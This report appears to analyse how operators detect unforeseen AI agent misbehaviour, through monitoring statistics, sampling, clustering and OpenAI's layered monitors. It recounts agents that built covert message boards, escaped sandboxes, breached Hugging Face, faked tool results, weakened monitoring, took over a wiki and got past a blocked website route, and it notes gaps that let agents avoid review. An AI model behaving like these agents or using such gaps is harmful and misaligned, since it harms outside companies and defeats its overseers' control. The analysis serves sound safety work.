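The lack of severe alerts is reassuring only if the reviewer would have detected a severe case. If it checked 20 million independent trajectories and would have detected every severe one, zero alerts rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1 in 6.7 million. If it would have detected only one severe case in ten, the limit is about 1 in 670,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the system missed in open-ended use, so nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth.

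Detection also depends on how much traffic is monitored. OpenAI reported coverage of 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, while the research group METR later estimated, for a different set of traffic, that 75% to 94% of agent activity from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

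### The four-layer system

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described the larger system it had built since the summer. The table is based on accounts in Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet, and NDTV Profit.

| Layer | What it does | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Light classifiers read the model's activations | Patterns that OpenAI considers worrying |
| 1. Reviewing model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Deception, unauthorised actions, attempts to manipulate evaluations |
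| 2. Investigating agents | Reconstruct the case from the agent's history and can run code in isolation | Incidents that need intervention, and behaviour worth studying |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Compares the transcript with network logs and other records | Grounds for alerting a person, and patterns that recur across cases |

Neither account describes a layer that scores behaviour by its distance from a reference set. The system is mostly a series of monitors for known categories of behaviour, each more thorough than the one before. The most open-ended part is the alignment investigator in layer 2, which looks for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate risk. But it normally examines only cases that the reviewing model has flagged, so it can't detect behaviour that the reviewing model classifies as routine.

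OpenAI set the probes to flag as many worrying cases as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. It also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of unflagged traffic because, according to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Probes learn from examples, so they may not respond to kinds of behaviour missing from those examples.

The 5% sample does not apply to the largest reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) or to internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit reports that all of this activity skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. The reviewing model can still miss things, and neither outlet mentions a random sample of the activity it passes.

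### What a random sample buys

Let s be the share of unflagged sessions that the operator samples, and m the number of harmful sessions that the probes missed. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

A random 5% sample of sessions has a 40% chance of including at least one of 10 missed sessions. The chance rises to just over 50% with 14 missed sessions and to 95% with 59.

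A harmful session in the sample is detected only if the reviewer recognises the problem. If the reviewer does so with probability d, the 5% in the formula becomes 5% times d.

| Chance that the reviewer recognises the problem | Chance of finding at least one of 10 missed sessions | Missed sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 59 |
| 50% | 22% | 119 |
| 10% | 5% | 598 |

For an unknown form of misalignment, d could be very low. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the "git log" trick to be routine until Zhong and colleagues showed it a description. If a reviewing model always makes that mistake, d is 0 for that behaviour, and even sampling 100% of the traffic would not catch it.

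A random 5% sample includes about 5% of every kind of behaviour, whether or not the probes respond to it, whereas Zhang and colleagues proved that every novelty score has blind spots. An agent also can't reduce its chance of selection by imitating normal behaviour. As noted earlier, the recall of a detector that assigns random scores only equals its false alarm rate, but this is less of a problem when the next step is a cheap automated review and the purpose is to check another detector.

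Suppose the company with a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, uses probes that catch eight of the ten and flag 1% of all sessions. The reviewing model then reads about 10,000 flagged sessions a day and 49,500 random ones. The random sessions are most of its workload but include a missed harmful session only once every ten days on average. The chance that they have included at least one reaches 95% after about a month. If the reviewing model has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the random sessions also produce about 50 false alarms a day, or 500 for every harmful session among them.

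The sample is therefore a slow way to catch any particular accident, but it is much better for measuring the probes, because each missed session in a 5% sample represents about 20 in the whole traffic. If the probes flag 80 real cases over some months and the reviewer finds 3 more in the sample, the probes probably missed about 60, for a recall of about 57%. With only three cases to go on, the true recall could be anywhere from about 31% to 87%. If the reviewer finds none, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the probes missed fewer than 59. All of these estimates are too optimistic if the reviewer fails to recognise some of the harmful sessions it reads.

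Many operators could not afford a 5% sample with full logs. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer networks, where engineers may log only one packet in 1,000. At that rate, a sample would have a 1% chance of including at least one of 10 missed sessions, and there would have to be about 3,000 missed sessions for the chance to reach 95%. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. An operator could likewise sample high-stakes agents at a higher rate, as long as the estimates account for the different rates.

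Sampling single sessions also misses patterns that exist only across sessions. In the earlier example, 500 agents together copy a customer database. A 5% sample includes about 25 of them, and each will look normal to the reviewer.

### Clustering conversations

Clustering examines many sessions together, so it doesn't require a threshold for any single one. Anthropic presented a tool of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. The method has five steps:

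1. A language model summarises each conversation.
2. Software computes a text embedding of each summary.
3. A clustering algorithm groups summaries with similar embeddings.
4. A language model gives each group a name.
5. A person reads the names and inspects the groups that look surprising.

Suppose 400 customers of an online shop discover that the shop's agent will cancel an order and place it again with a second discount. Each conversation on its own looks like an ordinary order change. But a group of conversations labelled "cancel and reorder to get another discount" would stand out to anyone reading the list of groups, even though nobody had thought to search for it.

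OpenAI has used clustering to look for failures in ChatGPT. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, starts from the idea that people react when a model fails them, sometimes without realising that it has. Language models search past conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT could have caused the change, and describe each problem. The method then groups these descriptions by theme. The data come only from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models.

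Some problems would be hard to specify in advance. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted the next step, instead of doing it. One question like this is harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. A third user gave an ambiguous instruction for a spreadsheet macro, and the resulting macro deleted whole rows. That mistake would have been hard to detect before the user ran the code and complained.

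Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful but weak filter. For example, if the mood gets worse in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest, a reviewer who reads only the filtered conversations will read an average of 50 for each violation and miss about 82% of all violations. Mood also provides little evidence when an agent runs for hours without interacting with a user, or when a user is happy with a harmful answer.

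Sheahan's method reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. The language models found these without a list of failures to look for. This is good evidence that the method can find common differences, but weaker evidence that it can find rare failures nobody has reported. In a separate test, more capable models were better at finding real problems and judging how serious they were. The test data contained far more problems than ordinary traffic does, so the scores do not apply to live use.

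### Why a rare behaviour may form no cluster

Suppose an operator divides a million conversations into 1,000 groups, averaging 1,000 conversations each. A dangerous behaviour that occurs ten times will probably not get its own group. If all ten end up in the same group, they make up 1% of it, and the group's name will describe the other 99%. A person who reads 20 of the group's conversations at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

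The ten cases may not be grouped together, because embeddings often group conversations by subject. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, found that agents' actions clustered by codebase. An agent that deceives ten users about ten different subjects may then add one case to each of ten groups. Summaries that describe the model's conduct instead of the subject would help, but somebody must decide which aspects of its conduct to record. For example, the summary "sent the customer the requested file" is the same whether or not the file went to the right person.

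More groups would separate rarer behaviours, but a person would have more group names to read. Privacy protection limits this benefit, because an operator who hides small groups so that nobody can identify their users also hides any behaviour that has occurred only a few times. Clustering avoids a threshold on single sessions but in effect sets one on frequency, so it is best suited to finding common behaviour that nobody has noticed.

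OpenAI uses a different method for failures too rare to appear in ordinary traffic. *How we measure alignment* describes the company's auditing agents, which repeatedly change a model's task and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour. The agents found, for example, models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that invented replacements for lost records. This method can reveal a problem before it harms anyone, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in use, because the agents create conditions that users may never create.

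### What security staff report

Most companies have smaller monitoring teams than Google or OpenAI. Some evidence about these companies comes from a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of respondents found it difficult to define normal behaviour for AI agents. Yet 87% of security teams described behavioural baselining (establishing what is normal for users or systems) as mostly or comprehensively operational.

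If the same people answered both questions, at least 30.6% of them, or about 160 people, gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because the question about baselining was not limited to agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that 76.2% keep baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half do so for agents.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. About 72% of respondents thought their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software accounts than by people, although fewer organisations keep baselines for software. Asked how well their organisation could establish and maintain baselines for agents, nearly half answered "not at all" and about two in five answered "very" or "extremely", so few chose an answer in between. Organisations may differ this much, or respondents may have understood "baseline" differently.

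The practical problems they describe are more informative than the percentages. One security chief mentioned AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic without knowing which agent caused it, which makes it hard to build a reference set for that agent. A security leader in healthcare described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector with a 90-day reference set would treat each return as new.

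Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies don't have a good list of the agents they run. She recommends making one and giving each agent an owner who decides what is normal for it. This is sensible advice, but Abnormal AI gains if customers believe that monitoring agents is important and that they do it badly. If the 525 respondents were a random sample, the 43.6% figure would be accurate to within about four percentage points, but the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions could easily shift it by more.

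### Missed cases, tired staff and private data

The operators' accounts do not show how many cases their monitors miss. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and it has replayed the Hugging Face intrusion with its current monitors running. These tests use behaviour that somebody has already studied or invented. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two sister models, but acknowledged that it had optimised the instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, the company gave no detection rates.

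In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear. Its internal results reflect how its own researchers work, so they may not apply to a bank or a hospital. The document also describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered monitoring notifications. Any security team would watch for disabled alerts, but few would have predicted that this misunderstanding would cause them.

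False alarms limit how OpenAI uses its alerts. Only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour, Diario TI reports. For most other traffic, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours, and it has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. Staff may therefore not read a result until morning, even if the system reviewed the session within minutes. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes. In Abnormal AI's survey, just over half of the respondents needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly of any kind, which is long enough for an agent to take many more actions.

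Srikumar and Nguyen describe similar limits for other companies. A bank that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call would produce more data than it could practically keep and process, and the records may be spread among several firms that don't share them. Hiring more people to sort alerts would not be enough, because a reviewer needs to know the law and the business when an alarm concerns a possibly discriminatory decision.

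In response to people who would restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them, Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions assume operators can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. This is a good argument for novelty detectors, random samples and clustering. It is weaker for known-category monitors, because they also depend on somebody having predicted the kind of failure. Most of the systems that Google and OpenAI have described are known-category monitors.

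Privacy rules limit what operators can see of their customers' agents. OpenAI runs a version of its system on external use of its most capable cyber models, but does not routinely send flagged cases from that use to its own staff. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Where OpenAI has promised a customer not to retain data, the monitor may have less context. The system also covers only one of two developer interfaces to the models.

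## Incidents: what the alarms showed and how people read them

In July 2026, during internal evaluations of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain them. The case matters for novelty detection because OpenAI has published the history of its alarms, including those that staff received and set aside.

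### From the first note to the breach

On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed for its task. It left a note in a shared software package service, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. The agents wrote to it with credentials OpenAI had given them, so at first a log would have shown familiar accounts saving files.

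| Date | What drew attention | How staff read it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report gives no assessment from the time | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged port sweeps, which check computers for open connections | Responders traced them to a hacking evaluation that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
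| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Responders linked them to the same evaluation, but not yet to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and made the link on 20 July |

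The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data were affected.

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI's research systems. Responders connected the two attacks a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

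General security tools therefore responded to behaviour that nobody had planned for. They could detect side effects such as port sweeps and unusual calls, although they were not set up to detect agents leaving each other notes. The first alert came 46 days after the first note, which is slow, but two weeks before the breach.

This history rests on OpenAI's own account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The company's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside the investigation's scope, so the report doesn't confirm the alarm history. OpenAI's account is at least partly against its own interest, because the company conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, as Metz and Stone point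 out in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

### How the evaluation explained the alarms away

A port sweep is alarming on an office network but close to routine in a test that asks agents to hack software. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves an escape, and half of all escapes include a port sweep. If only one ordinary run in 10,000 includes a sweep, then a run with a sweep has an 83% chance of involving an escape. If one ordinary run in five includes a sweep, the chance is only 0.25%.

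Even a 0.25% chance of an escape may justify stopping the run. If a pause costs $10,000 and an escape that nobody stops costs $10 million, pausing pays whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.1%. These costs are invented, but a company can usually restart an evaluation, and it can't undo a break-in at another company.

Besides seeing the port sweeps, the responders in June also knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. Tracing the activity to an evaluation ruled out an outside attacker but did not show whether anyone had allowed the agents to do this.

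What they had learned did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert, who did not know about the message board or what the messages meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their staff responded to a security fault by removing shared credentials, blocking the vulnerable routes and rebuilding the service. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but on 8 July, a day after evaluations resumed, agents made a new one by writing messages in folder names. Their model had trained while the first board existed, and the repairs did not change what it had learned.

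Closing an alarm with an explanation has much the same effect as adding the behaviour to the reference set, because the next occurrence looks familiar. Operators can limit this effect by recording why they closed each alarm and attaching the reason to later alarms about the same system. In July, this would have alerted the people investigating the outage to the message board.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false positive. It is unclear whether this rule would have stopped the June run, because the responders had correctly identified the source of the port sweeps and somebody might still have closed the alert on those grounds. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That would have covered the message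 board, but only because this kind of behaviour is now a known category.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that check models' reasoning and actions for misaligned behaviour during the July evaluations. This is consistent with a Reuters account cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that evaluations often run in parallel and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up.

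### A flat total and a rising part

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat during training, but the rate of more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

A monitor of the overall rate would have detected little. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 runs involve unauthorised communication, and the number of serious cases among them rises from 1 to 20. If the 19 additional serious cases replace less serious ones, the total stays at 100. If they add to the existing cases, the total rises to 119, which is less than two standard deviations above the average. A control chart with a band of three standard deviations would not raise an alarm in either case.

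Counting serious cases separately requires deciding beforehand what makes a case serious. OpenAI made this distinction in hindsight, and it improved its monitors' recall for the behaviours in the incident before measuring the rates. The curves are good evidence that the change took place, but weaker evidence that an operator would have thought to plot them in June.

Another clue was available before the agents acted. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. This group made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. An operator could use such facts to decide which runs to monitor most closely, since an agent that can't succeed by permitted means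 has more reason to try others.

### What investigators found in the records

METR found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands in the experiments, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, the board contained about 1.2 million entries.

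The participating agents were easy to find afterwards because they began their messages with "zz" so that the messages would appear at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order. A plain text search for the board's location followed by "zz" found 1,196 transcripts. The same search would have worked on 8 July, but nobody had a reason to try it then.

A novelty detector might have had trouble with these records, because a legitimate download would have been the outlier if this log were the reference set. The part of the package service that held the board contained about 20 million entries. METR sampled the entries that were not messages and judged that over 90% were also connected with cheating on cyber tasks, while fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

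About 7% of the transcripts were also unreliable, because agents had faked the results of tool calls to fool the program they believed would score their work. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, and the preparations for it remained visible in the transcripts. But its automated search missed some known cases, and METR can't rule out subtler ones.

METR had to leave much of the reading to AI reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer marked the first review as possibly overstating the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved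 the change. OpenAI has used the same model for monitoring, though with different instructions, so reviewing models may explain alarms away as people do.

### The replay

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded, layered monitoring system running. Business Today's article on OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the system alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes responders could have interrupted the agents well before they reached external services.

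The lead time depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's August timeline, agents made their first outside connection after the rebuild just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first obtained data from a Hugging Face server. An alert 30 minutes after that connection would have come about 76 hours before the breach. The figure of 30 hours therefore probably refers to a later escape, on the night of 9 July. By then, agents had already run code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. If so, the alert would have come early enough to protect Hugging Face but too late to protect that customer.

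The replay is OpenAI's own test on an incident it had already studied, and, as Diario TI notes, nobody has published an independent validation. A monitor that fails on a known case would be of little use, so passing is a minimum requirement. The published accounts also don't include the number of alerts the system would have raised about the other agents in the same evaluations, all of which were supposed to be hacking something.

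A replay also guarantees that the monitor receives the activity, which may not happen in live use. For three weeks in July and August, METR and Redwood Research tested a pre-expansion version of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Diario TI reports that this version reviewed an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. Because of a different gap, the monitor may have left unchecked about 10% of the coding traffic it should have covered between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these weaknesses, but the testers did not assess the newer system.

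Finally, the replay ends with the alert, so it does not show how staff would respond. The real alert of 27 June came much earlier than the one in the replay, and staff let the run continue, so a faster alarm would not have solved OpenAI's problem in June. Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach either, because the agents in July found a new way out.

### A live alert in September

In September 2026, a model in a training run used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune.

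This case is better evidence than the replay because nobody had arranged it or knew the answer beforehand. It also shows how staff responded to strange behaviour in a training run. They could have dismissed it as expected, as they had in June, but this time they investigated while the run was still under way.

By September, though, OpenAI was specifically looking for agents that escape to the internet, a behaviour it had learned about in July. The alert shows that OpenAI could detect another example of that behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could detect behaviour that has no name yet. One detection in one case is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a recall as low as 5%. Even that calculation assumes that OpenAI would have learned of the case without the alert, because otherwise a miss would have left no record.

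### Harm in familiar form

The Medicare case that Chetan Arora described to The Indian Express involved much more ordinary actions. After the Medicare website blocked one route, OpenAI's agent used another to reach non-public files.

Suppose 2% of an agent's research sessions include a refusal followed by a successful second attempt, and one in 1,000 of those sessions reaches a private file. A rule that flags this sequence would raise 20,000 alarms per million sessions, and 20 of them would concern private files. A reviewer who knew whether each file was public could separate the cases almost perfectly, but the agent's log may not record this.

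Agents can also weaken the monitoring itself during routine work. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that this had happened in two internal coding jobs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and published an account of the incident in May. Before the release, offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

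Praise and agreement are common in normal conversations, so a detector that scored answers one at a time would probably have found nothing unusual. The update changed how often they occurred. Suppose the share of flattering answers rose from 5% to 15%. A sample of 200 answers from each version would then contain about 10 flattering answers from the old version and 30 from the new one, a difference of more than three standard deviations. Counting flattering answers would be enough to detect that, but the user tests measured approval. Since flattery can raise approval, testing more users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

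The testers who felt that something was off were acting as novelty detectors, with their experience of earlier versions as the reference set. They had noticed a real change but could not say exactly what was wrong, and OpenAI gave more weight to tests that produced clear results. An operator who wants to catch unforeseen behaviour needs a way for a vague objection to delay a release, at least until somebody has looked into it. This will delay some releases unnecessarily, because testers will sometimes object to a harmless change of style.

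### Incidents that nobody reports

Every case so far is known because someone noticed it and OpenAI or someone else made it public. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after the report, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, partly by rebuilding deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone with access to its log could have detected the change by counting edits, without embeddings or a carefully chosen threshold, but the public didn't learn of it until months later.

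OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. It added that the field has no clear standard for reporting such cases, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The first part of this explanation resembles how people read the June alarm. Once people decide that a case is of a familiar type, they have less reason to report it, even if its scale is new.

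Lists of incidents therefore partly reflect which companies publish them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany its new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also warns that the public material on many incidents is very limited, which makes them hard to interpret.

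A behaviour becomes a public case only if someone notices it, recognises it as a problem and reports it. Ten public cases would represent about 80 real ones if each step happened half the time, and about 10,000 if each happened one time in ten. We can't tell from case reports which figure is closer, because they cover only the behaviours that passed all three steps.

Two separate searches of the same logs could give a rough estimate of how many incidents occurred. Suppose a company's monitors find 30 incidents and outside auditors find 20, with six in common. The monitors caught six of the auditors' 20, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, their 30 imply a total of about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The calculation requires the two searches to be independent. If both relied on the same reviewing model, they would tend to find the same incidents,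 and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would also omit any behaviour that both searches classed as ordinary.
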